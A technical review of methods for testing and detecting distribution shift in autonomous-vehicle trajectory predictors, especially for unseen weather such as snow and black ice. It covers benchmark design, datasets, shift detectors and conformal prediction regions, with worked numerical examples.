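A test for an unseen condition needs training data that never contain the condition and test data that do. Researchers usually split an existing dataset rather than record new data. They rank its scenes by one property, withhold those at one end for testing, and train the predictor on the rest. In *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) call this testing on sliced data, and distinguish it from testing on perturbed data, where the tester alters the inputs. Their examples slice data by danger, type of path and location, but not by weather.

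### ControlledShifts

In August 2026, Navarro and colleagues turned this method into a general procedure, ControlledShifts, which uses two functions. A characterization function $c$ takes a scene $s$ and returns a description $c(s)$, such as a number. A splitting function $f$ uses the description to label the scene "seen" or "unseen". For example, if $c$ counts the pedestrians in a scene, $f$ can withhold the 15% of scenes with the most pedestrians. All the scenes come from one collection, so a change of sensors or map format cannot explain a difference in error.

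Navarro and colleagues applied the procedure to about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo data. They used 70% for training, 15% to measure the error on seen scenes and 15% as unseen scenes. Their three benchmarks use different properties:

- **Background agents.** The function $c$ counts the road users that, according to human annotators, do not affect how the vehicle at the centre of the scene drives. The benchmark withholds the scenes with the most of them and deletes these road users from the input. Ideally, the forecast for the central vehicle would not change.
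- **Safety relevance.** Each scene gets a score for how much danger the central vehicle has to anticipate, and the benchmark withholds the highest-scoring scenes.
- **Road layout.** The function $c$ converts the map into a network and describes its shape. The benchmark withholds the most distinctive groups of maps, which turn out to be mostly long, straight roads with few crossings.

None of the three is weather, which Navarro and colleagues say is not generally available in driving datasets made of tracks.

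Navarro and colleagues tested four predictors (AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and MTR), all built on the transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input to relate to each other. A fifth, "naive" predictor receives only a past track, without the map or the other traffic. They also trained a version of each predictor on a random split, where the mean minFDE differs by less than 1% between the two sets. They trained each version only once, so differences of a few percent between predictors could be due to chance.

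### Quality and stability

Because a small increase in error can simply mean a weak predictor, as in the Shifts challenge, ControlledShifts gives each predictor two scores, each of which compares it with a reference. For an error measure $m$, the ratio on one set of scenes is

$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{reference}}}{m_{\text{predictor}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the predictor has a smaller error than the reference. The score on a benchmark combines the ratios for seen and unseen scenes and averages over the set $M$ of five measures:

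$$r = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \sqrt{\rho_{\text{seen}}\;\rho_{\text{unseen}}}$$

A predictor's quality is measured relative to the naive predictor on the same benchmark, and its stability relative to its own performance when trained and tested on the random split.

Wayformer's minFDE on the random split is 2.306 metres on the first set and 2.327 on the second. On the background-agents benchmark it is 2.426 metres on seen scenes and 2.944 on unseen ones. The stability ratios are 2.306/2.426 = 0.951 and 2.327/2.944 = 0.790, and their geometric mean is 0.867. The table repeats the calculation for all five measures. (Brier-FDE adds a penalty to the minFDE if the predictor gave its best path a low probability. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a forecast path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path.)

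| Measure | Ratio, seen | Ratio, unseen | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-FDE | 0.962 | 0.805 | 0.880 |
| minFDE | 0.951 | 0.790 | 0.867 |
| minADE | 0.954 | 0.784 | 0.865 |
| Miss rate | 0.930 | 0.755 | 0.838 |
| Collision rate | 0.896 | 1.452 | 1.140 |

The average is 0.918, which matches the published score of 0.917 apart from rounding. Without the collision rate, the average would be 0.86, so the fall in predicted collisions makes the loss of accuracy look smaller.

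Another weakness of stability is that it compares errors on different scenes. On the safety benchmark, Wayformer's minFDE is 11% higher on unseen scenes than on seen ones, yet its stability score is 1.033, better than with no shift. The benchmark has removed the dangerous scenes from the seen set, which makes that set easier than a random sample and raises the score. The naive predictor has the highest average stability, although its final error is around 10 metres.

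### Why one metric is not enough

The next table gives the average change from seen to unseen scenes across all five predictors.

| Split | minFDE | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Background agents | +21% | −22% |
| Safety relevance | +11% | +26% |
| Road layout | +13% | −5% |

A test should report both collisions and minFDE, because the two can rank the same benchmarks differently. On the background-agents benchmark, collisions fall even though the forecast paths are further from the path the vehicle actually took. Navarro and colleagues explain that the forecasts rarely collide with the road users who do matter. Deleting the background agents may have caused much of the fall, because it leaves fewer road users for a forecast to hit. However, an appendix describes the unseen scenes as densely populated with background agents, so it is not entirely clear what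 the predictors received. The safety benchmark looks the mildest of the three by minFDE but has by far the largest rise in collisions.

In a snowstorm, forecasts could also become less accurate while predicted collisions fall, if fewer people drive and those who do leave longer gaps.

### Withholding the most dangerous scenes

The safety benchmark builds on *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023), which scores each scene using measures such as acceleration and time to collision. A scene in which a driver avoided a collision by braking early can look harmless by these measures, so *SafeShift* also scores a version in which a road user continues along its lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might, and keeps the higher of the two scores for each road user.

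Stoler and colleagues withheld the top 20% of about 170,000 Waymo scenes. MTR's minADE hardly changed, from 0.72 metres on seen scenes to 0.74 on unseen ones, but its collision rate (the average number of other road users' actual paths that a forecast path hits) rose from 0.044 to 0.100. Some of this increase comes from the scenes themselves, since the recorded tracks also overlap more often in the withheld scenes, at 0.017 compared with 0.005. After subtracting these figures, MTR's collision rate is still more than twice as high on unseen scenes (0.083) as on seen ones (0.039).

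The remedy in *SafeShift* gives dangerous scenes more weight in training, adds the constant-speed score to the predictor's inputs, and trains the predictor to give more probability to paths that avoid collisions. MTR's collision rate on the withheld scenes fell by 14%, to 0.086. *SafeShift* describes the worsening of MTR's other scores as slight, but its minADE rose by 20%, from 0.74 to 0.89 metres. For an older predictor, A-VRNN, the remedy reduced collisions by 6% and also made the forecasts more accurate.

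The constant-speed scenes could be useful for testing predictors on slippery roads. A car that brakes from 50 km/h on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 covers 37 metres in three seconds, compared with 42 metres if it does not brake. A high constant-speed score in a dry scene therefore indicates that a patch of ice could have caused a crash there.

### How different are two datasets?

A tester can also measure how much the withheld data differ from the training data before training a predictor. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, trained a network to summarise scenes from 24 datasets as points in a shared space, then described each dataset by the centre and spread of its points. They measure the difference between an evaluation dataset $e$ and a training dataset $t$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.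 For a single quantity with the same mean in both datasets and standard deviations $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_t$, it is

$$D(e \,\|\, t) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_t^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_e^2}\right)$$

The divergence is 0.65 when the training data are three times as spread out as the evaluation data, but 2.90 when the spreads are swapped, because many test scenes then lie outside what the predictor has learned. The divergence between real datasets is also asymmetric. It is 358 for training on Waymo and evaluating on nuScenes, and 36,602 for training on nuScenes and evaluating on Waymo.

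Westny and colleagues then trained a predictor on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs of training and test datasets. The rank correlation between divergence and minADE was 0.811, where 1 would mean that the pairs had the same order on both measures. Some of this correlation comes from obvious differences, such as between pedestrian recordings and motorway traffic, so divergence may be less reliable for comparing two sets of urban driving in different weather.

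The divergence between dry and snowy scenes from one city could show whether people move differently in snow. It would be less informative about black ice, because the summaries use only motion, type of road user and the map, and a car on black ice moves normally until its driver brakes or turns.

### Separating the place from the condition

To apply the ControlledShifts procedure to weather, a tester needs a function $c$ that returns each scene's weather condition and a splitting function that withholds scenes with a given condition, such as snow. But as in Shifts, the location can then change along with the weather. The recordings in *Beyond Features* (2025) come from Stuttgart and from Sunnyvale in California, where it almost never snows, so nearly all the snowy scenes in such a dataset would also have German roads and drivers.

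The test should cover two places, each under the same two conditions. It also needs two predictors, one trained only on dry scenes from place A and the other trained on the same number of scenes from place A, some of them snowy. The table shows invented minADE values in metres.

| Test scenes | Trained on dry scenes | Trained on dry and snowy scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Place A, dry | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Place A, snowy | 0.90 | 0.75 |
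| Place B, dry | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Place B, snowy | 1.25 | 0.95 |

With the first predictor alone, snow in place A seems to add 0.10 metres of error. But the second predictor's error on the same scenes is only 0.75 metres, because slower traffic covers less distance. Never having seen snow therefore adds 0.15 metres, or 20%, to the error in place A, and 0.30 metres in place B. A test that compared only dry scenes in A with snowy scenes in B would show an increase of 0.45 metres, of which 0.20 comes from the place, 0.10 from the snow, and 0.15 appears only when both change together.

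Two places are still a small sample, and a city contains many kinds of road, so it is better to drive the same routes in every condition. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a small camera dataset that combines four routes with three types of weather and three levels of light, plus one extra lighting condition on the campus route, for 25 combinations. Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026), in *Boreas Road Trip*, recorded nine routes about six times each. They note that datasets with many different roads make it hard to separate the effect of the road from that of the weather, while repeated drives on one road encourage developers to build methods that work only there.

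The tester should withhold whole days rather than individual scenes. Otherwise, training and test scenes can come from the same snowfall, as in SWIFT's evaluation on Ithaca365.

### Labelling the road as well as the sky

A tester needs separate labels for what is falling and what is on the road, because precipitation tags like those in Shifts do not cover the road surface. The test should include both falling snow over a cleared road and packed snow under a clear sky. If errors rise only in falling snow, the cause is more likely to be poor visibility or damaged object tracks. If they rise only on packed snow, it is more likely to be reduced grip or covered lane lines.

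Labeling mistakes can also leave the withheld condition in the training data. If a classifier labels 100,000 scenes as free of ice and is wrong about 1% of them, the predictor still learns from 1,000 icy scenes. Date, temperature and road-sensor records could help find many of these mistakes.

### How many slides are enough?

Suppose one car in 1,000 slides on a snowy road. A tester needs to record about 3,000 cars for a 95% chance of seeing at least one slide, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. Recording 30,000 cars would give about 30 slides. If the predictor missed half of them, its 50% miss rate would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish two similar predictors. The tester should still report results for the sliding cars separately, since an average over all 30,000 would hide the errors on them.

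The number of separate snowfalls also matters, because cars on the same street on the same morning meet the same ice. Chowdhury and colleagues base their sensor forecasts on DSERT-RoLL, a dataset of 190 driving sequences in six weather conditions. Their evaluation in heavy snow uses 13 short clips from only two sequences. Clips from the same sequence are so alike that the result is closer to two observations than to 13.

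### Measuring the true path in snow

Snow can damage the recorded paths against which the tester scores a forecast. Suppose a predictor has a typical (root mean square) error of 0.80 metres, and snow adds random errors of 0.3 metres to the recorded positions along each of the two horizontal axes. The measured error becomes

$$\sqrt{0.80^2 + 2 \times 0.3^2} = 0.91 \text{ metres}$$

This is an increase of 13%, close to SWIFT's 15% increase from sunny to snowy scenes, even though the predictor is no worse. Tracking software can also hide errors. If it assumes that cars move smoothly, it may record a skid as an ordinary turn.

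The tester therefore needs a measurement that does not depend on the camera or lidar. Lisus and colleagues locate their own car with satellite positioning, motion sensors and a wheel encoder. On six of their nine routes, positions from different drives agree to within 3 centimetres along each axis, but on the urban route they agree only to within 80 centimetres. This equipment locates only the car that carries it. A tester could install it in a few other cars, drive them through the scene, and compare their true paths with the lidar tracks recorded in snow. This would measure the tracking error, though only for cars whose drivers know about the test.

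Cars can also report their own positions by radio. *CAMNet* (2025) uses such messages, which 11 roadside units collected over about a month in Modena, Italy. Falling snow would not hide a car that reports its own position, but the method misses most pedestrians and cyclists, and every car without a transmitter.

### Which public datasets could support the test?

Few datasets combine tracks with information about road or weather conditions. Westny and colleagues' overview of 24 datasets lists location, type of road user, sensor, map and size, but not weather. Researchers can add labels later if the dataset includes images. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) suggests doing so for nuScenes, which has no snow. The *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023), recorded across Europe, has weather labels for its single images. NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore* is a subset of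 a much larger collection, with 306,152 clips from 25 countries.

| Dataset | Amount | Information on the condition | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 600,000 scenes from six places | Precipitation and season | No surface labels |
| Ithaca365 | 40 drives on one route | Sun, rain, snow, night | One route, few snowfalls |
| DSERT-RoLL | 190 sequences | Six weather conditions | Two test sequences in heavy snow |
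| Zenseact | 1,473 sequences of 20 seconds, 29 longer drives | Weather, for 100,000 single images | Single images contain no motion |
| Boreas Road Trip | 60 drives on nine routes | Snow on some drives | Made for locating the vehicle itself, not for predicting others |
| NVIDIA NCore | About 1,100 clips | No weather labels listed | Software estimated the positions of road users |

NVIDIA's licence also counts benchmarking results as confidential information, which could prevent a tester from publishing them.

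Shifts is the dataset closest to ready for this test. Its standard split leaves out about 66,000 Moscow scenes with precipitation, and the other cities supply both dry and wet scenes, so a researcher could train both predictors and fill all four rows of the two-by-two design without recording new data. This would measure how much unseen precipitation worsens predictions, but not the effect of an unseen road surface.

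The season tag is a rough substitute for the condition of the road surface. Leaving every winter scene out of training would remove nearly all snow-covered roads. It would also remove most driving on short, dark days, so the researcher would have to compare scenes at the same time of day and in similar light.

### Can simulated weather replace real weather?

Simulation can provide as much bad weather as a tester wants. The simplest method is to add weather to existing images, as Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes do by adding fog or rain to street images from clear days. Like the artificial haze in the pedestrian recordings, this tests how a predictor handles poor images but not how it handles changes in traffic when it rains.

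Generated video could also turn bad weather into sunny weather. *MeteoVerse* (2026) presents a video generator trained on more than 50,000 real clips of rain, snow and fog. Real pairs of the same scene in sunny and bad weather are hard to obtain, so the training method starts with a bad-weather clip and generates a sunny counterpart. A tester could run a predictor on both versions. If the error is lower on the sunny version, the way the weather looked contributed to the error, and if it stays high, the cause is probably how people drove in that weather. This works only if every car follows the same path in both versions, which the tester would have to check.

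A tester can simulate low grip by changing the recorded motion. For example, a car recorded on a dry road that brakes at 4 m/s² from 11 m/s stops after about 15 metres. If its braking is capped at 0.98 m/s², as on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, it travels 36 metres in four seconds and is still moving. This motion is roughly realistic for a driver who does not notice the ice, but most drivers on a visibly snowy road would have approached more slowly. A test made only of such scenes would therefore include too many sliding cars and too few cautious drivers.

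Stoler and colleagues warn that artificial behaviour and inaccurate physics in simulators can leave models unprepared for real roads. Failures in simulation are also hard to interpret. Navarro and colleagues note that a large error can come from implausible simulated motion rather than a weakness in the predictor. Where real data exist, a tester can check for this by running several predictors in real and simulated light snow on the same streets. If the predictors rank in the same order and their errors increase by similar amounts in both, it is reasonable to use the simulation for somewhat heavier snow. The same check gives less support for simulating black ice, because drivers can see light snow and slow down for it but often can't see black ice.

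## Can a vehicle notice while driving that conditions are unfamiliar?

A vehicle can notice some unfamiliar scenes, but the best detector tested on Shifts would probably miss most of them unless it also raised many false alarms. Current predictors are better at a different task, which is flagging individual forecasts that are likely to be wrong. An unfamiliar scene can be easy to forecast. For example, a predictor trained in Moscow will correctly forecast that a parked car in Tel Aviv stays where it is. A forecast can also fail in a familiar scene, such as when a driver in Moscow turns without indicating.

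Testers usually score both kinds of detector by AUROC. For shift detection, AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen shifted scene a higher score than a randomly chosen in-domain one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

### Retention curves

Malinin and colleagues use a retention curve to test whether a predictor's uncertainty matches its errors. The tester replaces the most uncertain forecast with the true path, as if a human had stepped in, and records the average error that remains. The tester then repeats this with the next most uncertain forecast until all have been replaced. The table shows a made-up example with four forecasts, whose errors are 2.4, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2 metres.

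| Forecasts replaced | Largest errors first | Random order, on average | Smallest errors first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.275 | 0.500 | 0.725 |

A smaller area under the error-retention curve is better, but it can come from smaller errors as well as from better-ranked uncertainty. Ranking the predictions at random gives an area of half the average error, so comparing the actual area with that value separates the effect of the ranking from the size of the errors. On the Shifts evaluation data, the behavioural-cloning ensemble has a weighted ADE of 1.082 metres, so a random ranking would give an area of 0.541. The actual area is 0.258, less than half of that, so the ensemble's uncertainty is a useful guide to its errors.

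The same uncertainty barely detects shift. On the evaluation data, its AUROC is 52.1% for this ensemble and 50.9% for the deep imitative ensemble. Single networks of the two types reach 52.8% and 51.8%, respectively.

The two results are compatible because errors vary far more from one vehicle to the next than between Moscow and the other cities. Suppose that errors follow a log-normal distribution, with about two thirds of them within a factor of 2.7 of the median, and that shift makes every error 26% larger. Even a detector that used the exact errors would then have an AUROC of only about 56% at detecting shift. Malinin and colleagues similarly suggest that data uncertainty may be high in all scenes.

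Different measures of uncertainty may also suit different tasks. In a separate Shifts task, forecasting air temperature, disagreement between ensemble members detected shift with an AUROC of 78 to 80%. Total uncertainty reached only 66% but was better at finding large errors. The motion baselines' score depends on the probabilities the networks assign to their own best paths, so it mixes data uncertainty with knowledge uncertainty. A score that measured only disagreement might detect more shifted scenes.

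### Training uncertainty to match the error

Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, train a predictor to be uncertain when it is wrong. They sort forecasts into four groups by whether the error is low or high and whether the predictor is certain or uncertain. The training loss gains the extra term

$$L = -\ln \frac{n_{\text{low, certain}} + n_{\text{high, uncertain}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

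where each $n$ is the number of forecasts in a group. If 60 of 100 forecasts are accurate and certain and 15 are inaccurate and uncertain, the term is −ln 0.75 = 0.29. If the predictor then becomes uncertain about five inaccurate forecasts that it used to be certain about, the term falls to −ln 0.80 = 0.22. Training needs a loss that changes smoothly, so in practice each forecast counts as a fraction that depends on its error and certainty.

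Kose and colleagues tested the method on Shifts and counted a forecast as accurate if its ADE was below 1.6 metres. For a single behavioural-cloning network, the AUROC for telling inaccurate forecasts from accurate ones rose with the method from 75.6% to 81.1% on in-domain data and from 81.7% to 83.3% on shifted data. Uncertainty identified inaccurate forecasts slightly better in the unfamiliar cities than in Moscow, both with and without the method.

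The extra term can make the forecasts less accurate. Its basic form raised the network's weighted ADE from 1.48 to 1.88 metres, a 27% increase that Kose and colleagues describe as slight. Tripling the weight of forecasts that were both accurate and certain lowered the error to 1.46 metres, and they used this version for their main results.

The method can only learn from errors that occur in the training data, so a predictor trained on data without ice does not learn to predict high uncertainty for cars on black ice.

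### Forecasting the past

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, look for shift in the part of the track that the vehicle has already observed. Because the vehicle knows what happened there, it can check a forecast immediately. On Shifts, the method works as follows:

1. It takes a trained predictor and freezes its encoder, the part that turns the track and the surrounding scene into features. The predictor's own forecasts therefore do not change.
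2. It splits the observed five seconds into a first half of 12 positions and a second half of 13. Interpolation stretches both to 25 positions, the lengths for which the predictor was designed.
3. It trains a new decoder to forecast the second half from the encoder's features for the first half. The decoder outputs a probability distribution over paths, and the loss is low when the actual path has a high probability.
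4. While driving, it makes this forecast for each new scene, computes the loss, and scores the scene by the size of the loss gradient at the decoder's last layer.

If $h$ stands for the numbers that enter the last layer and $L_{\text{past}}$ for the loss, the score is

$$S = \lVert \nabla_h L_{\text{past}} \rVert_2$$

The gradient measures how sharply the loss would change if $h$ changed slightly. De Vita and colleagues interpret a large gradient as a sign that the network would have to change its internal representation of the scene a lot to fit what happened.

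The gradient can contain information that the loss does not, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the decoder forecasts one position with a normal distribution of mean $h$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Apart from a constant, the loss for an actual position $y$ is $(y-h)^2/(2\sigma^2) + \ln\sigma$, and the size of its gradient with respect to $h$ is $|y-h|/\sigma^2$. A forecast with a standard deviation of 1 metre that misses by 1 metre has a loss of 0.50 and a gradient of 1. One with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres that misses by 0.77 metres has almost the same loss, 0.49, but a gradient of 3.1, so the gradient gives more weight to confident mistakes.

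De Vita and colleagues report an AUROC of 71.0% on the Shifts evaluation data. The best earlier result was 56.8%, from the method of Wiederer and colleagues, which groups the training scenes into clusters and flags scenes that fit none of them. The next table shows how the result depends on the extra network's task and on the score. (The 71.3% comes from this comparison, a slightly different run from the main result.)

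| Task of the extra network | Loss | Gradient, all weights | Gradient, encoder output | Gradient, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the second half | 51.0% | 58.7% | 60.2% | 71.3% |
| Reconstruct the whole track | 50.0% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 50.6% |
| Fill in a randomly hidden half | 49.0% | 57.5% | 56.1% | 50.5% |

Only one combination goes much above 60%, reaching 71%. If De Vita and colleagues chose it by comparing results on these same scenes, it would probably score somewhat lower on new data.

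The results on Argoverse are a stronger reason for caution. De Vita and colleagues left right turns, left turns or fast driving out of the training data and then tried to detect them, with AUROCs of 71.3%, 70.3% and 79.2%. However, the gradients were often smaller for the unfamiliar scenes than for the familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern on Shifts, and the results varied more between runs. They suspect that training did not converge properly after they had removed so much data. Testers can reverse the score because they know which scenes are unfamiliar, but during a vehicle's first snowfall there would be no way to tell whether a high or a low score signals unfamiliar conditions.

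### Does the detector respond to the weather?

City and weather change together in the Shifts evaluation data, so the 71.0% AUROC cannot be attributed to weather. It is an average over the shifted scenes, at most 21% of which had precipitation. Even if the detector ranked every wet scene above every Moscow scene, its AUROC on the dry scenes would still have to be about 63% for the average to reach 71%. Most of the result must therefore come from scenes without rain or snow, and the detector might not respond to precipitation at all.

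For comparison, a perfect precipitation sensor would have an AUROC of at most about 60% on these data, because most of the shifted scenes are dry. A GPS receiver would reach 100%, because every shifted scene is in Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor. Since GPS can already detect that a vehicle has left Moscow, a neural network detector is most useful for changes that no simple sensor can measure.

The detector uses motion tracks and the map, not camera images, so falling snow affects its score only if the snow changes how cars move or makes the tracking less accurate. It cannot detect black ice while cars are still driving normally on it.

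### How many unfamiliar scenes would it catch?

The share of shifted scenes that a vehicle would catch depends on how many false alarms are acceptable, so it cannot be read directly from an AUROC. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of in-domain and shifted scenes both follow normal distributions with the same variance. The shifted mean is then $d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$ standard deviations above the in-domain mean, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If 5% of in-domain scenes trigger false alarms, the alarm threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the in-domain mean, and the detector catches a fraction $1 - \Phi(1.645 - d)$ of shifted scenes.

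| AUROC | Distance between the means | Shifted scenes caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 52.8% | 0.10 | 6% |
| 56.8% | 0.24 | 8% |
| 71.0% | 0.78 | 19% |
| 95.0% | 2.33 | 75% |

These figures depend on the assumed shapes of the distributions, and the real shapes may differ. Still, a detector with an AUROC of 71% can miss about four in five unfamiliar scenes, and most of its alarms could be false. For example, if 100 of 10,000 scenes are unfamiliar, it would catch 19 of them and raise 495 false alarms.

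A snowfall lasts much longer than a scene, however, so the vehicle can combine weak signals from many scenes. If it averaged the scores of 25 independent scenes, the means would be five times as far apart relative to the spread, and it would detect about 99% of snowfalls at the same false-alarm rate. Scenes a few seconds apart on the same street are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

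### Watching forecast errors over time

A vehicle can also wait to see what the other road users do and compare their paths with its forecasts. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, add up this evidence with CUSUM, a standard method for finding the moment at which a stream of data changes. After each error $e_t$, the running total becomes

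$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

where $f$ is the distribution of errors in normal driving and $g$ the distribution after the change. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold. Suppose both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and that the mean is 1 metre before the change and 2 metres after it. Each error then adds $e_t - 1.5$. Errors of 1.0, 2.5, 0.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 2.4 metres give totals of 0, 1.0, 0.3, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.0, so a threshold of 2.5 triggers the alarm at the sixth error. A single bad forecast is not enough.

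Guo and Su found that prediction errors also switch between a low and a high level in normal driving. The high level accounts for 6 to 42% of the errors, depending on the dataset and predictor. A single alarm threshold is therefore too sensitive at a busy junction or too slow on an open highway, so their method adapts the threshold to the current error level. It takes 5.1 milliseconds per step, including the forecast, compared with 38.7 for an ensemble. The AUROC was 95% when the method was given the error distribution for the unfamiliar condition in advance. Without that distribution, which a vehicle wouldn't have in an unseen condition, the AUROC was 89.5% and the alarm came after 12.4 steps instead of 8.2.

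*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes a later method that compares blocks of 50 errors, including how each error follows the one before, with the pattern in the training data. Its AUROC was 93% on highways, 89% in mixed urban traffic and 84% in dense, unstructured traffic. When set to catch 95% of the shifted cases, it also raised false alarms in 24 to 39% of the normal ones.

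These figures are much higher than the 71% on Shifts, but they come from artificial data. Guo and Su list snow-covered roads among the hazards they want to represent, yet they created all their shifted data by moving recorded tracks by up to 1 metre in ways that cause large errors. In the 2026 study, this raised the ADE by an average of 148%. The change of city and weather in Shifts raised the baselines' minADE by only 24 to 31%, so a real snowfall could be much harder to detect.

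Error monitoring also involves a delay, because a vehicle cannot fully score a three-second forecast until three seconds later. The monitor therefore cannot warn about the first car that slides, but it may help with later ones if enough of the errors in the meantime are unusually large.

### Forecast regions with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction turns a forecast into a region that contains the true position with a chosen probability. The method, which *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) applies to forecast paths, needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Suppose an engineer sorts the errors of 99 past forecasts from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th error. If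 the 90th error is 1.8 metres, a circle of radius 1.8 metres around the next forecast contains the true position with a probability of at least 90%.

The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new errors is equally likely. If the 99 errors come from dry roads and the next one from ice, the new error is more likely to be near the top of the list, and the 90% no longer holds.

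Shift can also make the regions too large. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated regions on slow traffic in nuScenes and tested them on traffic faster than 5 m/s. The regions contained 99.8% of the true paths instead of the intended 90%, apparently because faster cars drove straighter. The paper concludes that a speed shift never makes the regions too small, but it tested only the shift from slow to fast traffic, and regions calibrated on fast traffic might well be too small for slow traffic. In another test, the regions contained close to 90% of the true paths in unfamiliar pedestrian scenes, but only after calibration on half of the data from each new scene, which a vehicle entering its first snowstorm would not have.

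Even without distribution shift, the guarantee is an average over all road users. If one car in 1,000 slides, every sliding car can fall outside its predicted region while the overall hit rate stays above 90%. The calibration data can also be unrepresentative by chance. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested forecasts on nuScenes and found that the standard method met its target on average but not reliably enough for individual calibration sets.

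An engineer can allow for a limited shift by making the regions larger. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) sets the enlargement using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most 5 percentage points, a region calibrated for 95% still contains at least 90% of the true positions. If the distance could be 10 points or more, guaranteeing 90% would require calibrating for 100%, which gives no useful region. When the share of wet scenes rises from 10% to 60%, the distance can be as much as 50 points if errors on wet and dry roads are very different. *When Environments Shift* (2026) also has to assume a limit on the size of the shift, and nobody has measured that limit for an unseen condition.

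The regions can instead adapt during the drive. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022), they grow after true positions fall outside them and shrink after they have been larger than necessary. If snowfall makes most forecasts worse, the regions grow to compensate after some initial misses. This helps much less with rare slides, because the regions shrink again while most drivers are cautious and predictable.

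### Sensing the weather directly

A simpler alarm would compare the inferred condition with a list of conditions in the predictor's training data. If the cameras detected snow and the list didn't include it, the alarm would go off. The snow classifier needs only images of snow, which are much easier to collect than recordings of how traffic moves in it. Neither De Vita and colleagues nor Guo and Su compare their detectors with this alarm.

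An alarm that checks the current condition against a list of those seen in training fails when the condition is inferred wrongly, such as when a classifier mistakes black ice for wet asphalt. It can also miss an unfamiliar road surface if the list covers precipitation but not the surface, as in the Shifts dataset. Because the alarm detects only that a condition is new, it would go off throughout a snowfall even if most forecasts were still accurate.

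The approaches complement each other because a weather sensor can warn the vehicle before the first bad motion forecast, and an error monitor can detect problems that have no label. A temperature below freezing would also be a good reason to lower the error monitor's threshold, since a few large errors are then more likely to mean ice.

### What should the vehicle do after an alarm?

Malinin and colleagues suggest extra caution or help from a remote operator. Driving more slowly is the most general form of caution because the vehicle does not need to know which forecast is wrong. At 30 km/h instead of 50, it covers 25 metres instead of 42 during a three-second forecast, and its braking distance falls by 64%. The vehicle can also slow down gradually, which matters when many alarms are false. A detector that checks every 10 seconds with a 5% false-alarm rate raises a false alarm about every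 three minutes. Slowing slightly each time is tolerable, but calling an operator or pulling over each time is not.

Another option is to give the planner larger forecast regions, but if they are too large, the vehicle can't move. Lanes are about 3.5 metres wide, so a region that extends 3 metres to each side of an oncoming car covers most of the vehicle's own lane. Larger regions also change the traffic being forecast. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that other road users react to a more cautious vehicle, which makes the earlier calibration outdated. Its method recalibrates the regions on data from the new behaviour and repeats this until they stop changing.

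The vehicle can also switch to a simpler predictor. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, combine the learned predictor MTR with a rule that every car continues at constant velocity. A separate network rates both forecasts for each scene and chooses one. It learns by comparing the forecasts with the actual path while MTR is still in training, so its training data also include many of MTR's early, poor forecasts. Li and colleagues tested the combination on a different dataset from the one used for training. The table gives the minADE in metres.

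| Training and test data | MTR | Constant velocity | Learned switch | Switch based on ensemble variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse | 6.85 | 3.27 | 3.05 | 4.19 |
| Trained on Argoverse, tested on Waymo | 5.03 | 6.57 | 4.41 | 6.15 |

The learned switch beat both of its components in both directions. The alternative, which switched to constant velocity whenever three versions of MTR disagreed too much, always did worse than the better component. In the second direction, it did even worse than using MTR all the time. On familiar data, the learned switch made forecasts slightly less accurate because it sometimes chose the wrong component.

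All these errors are still very large. MTR's minADE on Argoverse is only 0.41 metres when it is trained there, so the change of dataset made the error almost 17 times as large. No change of city in Shifts had an effect anywhere near that large, which suggests that technical differences between the datasets contributed. The benefit in an unfamiliar snowfall could be much smaller.

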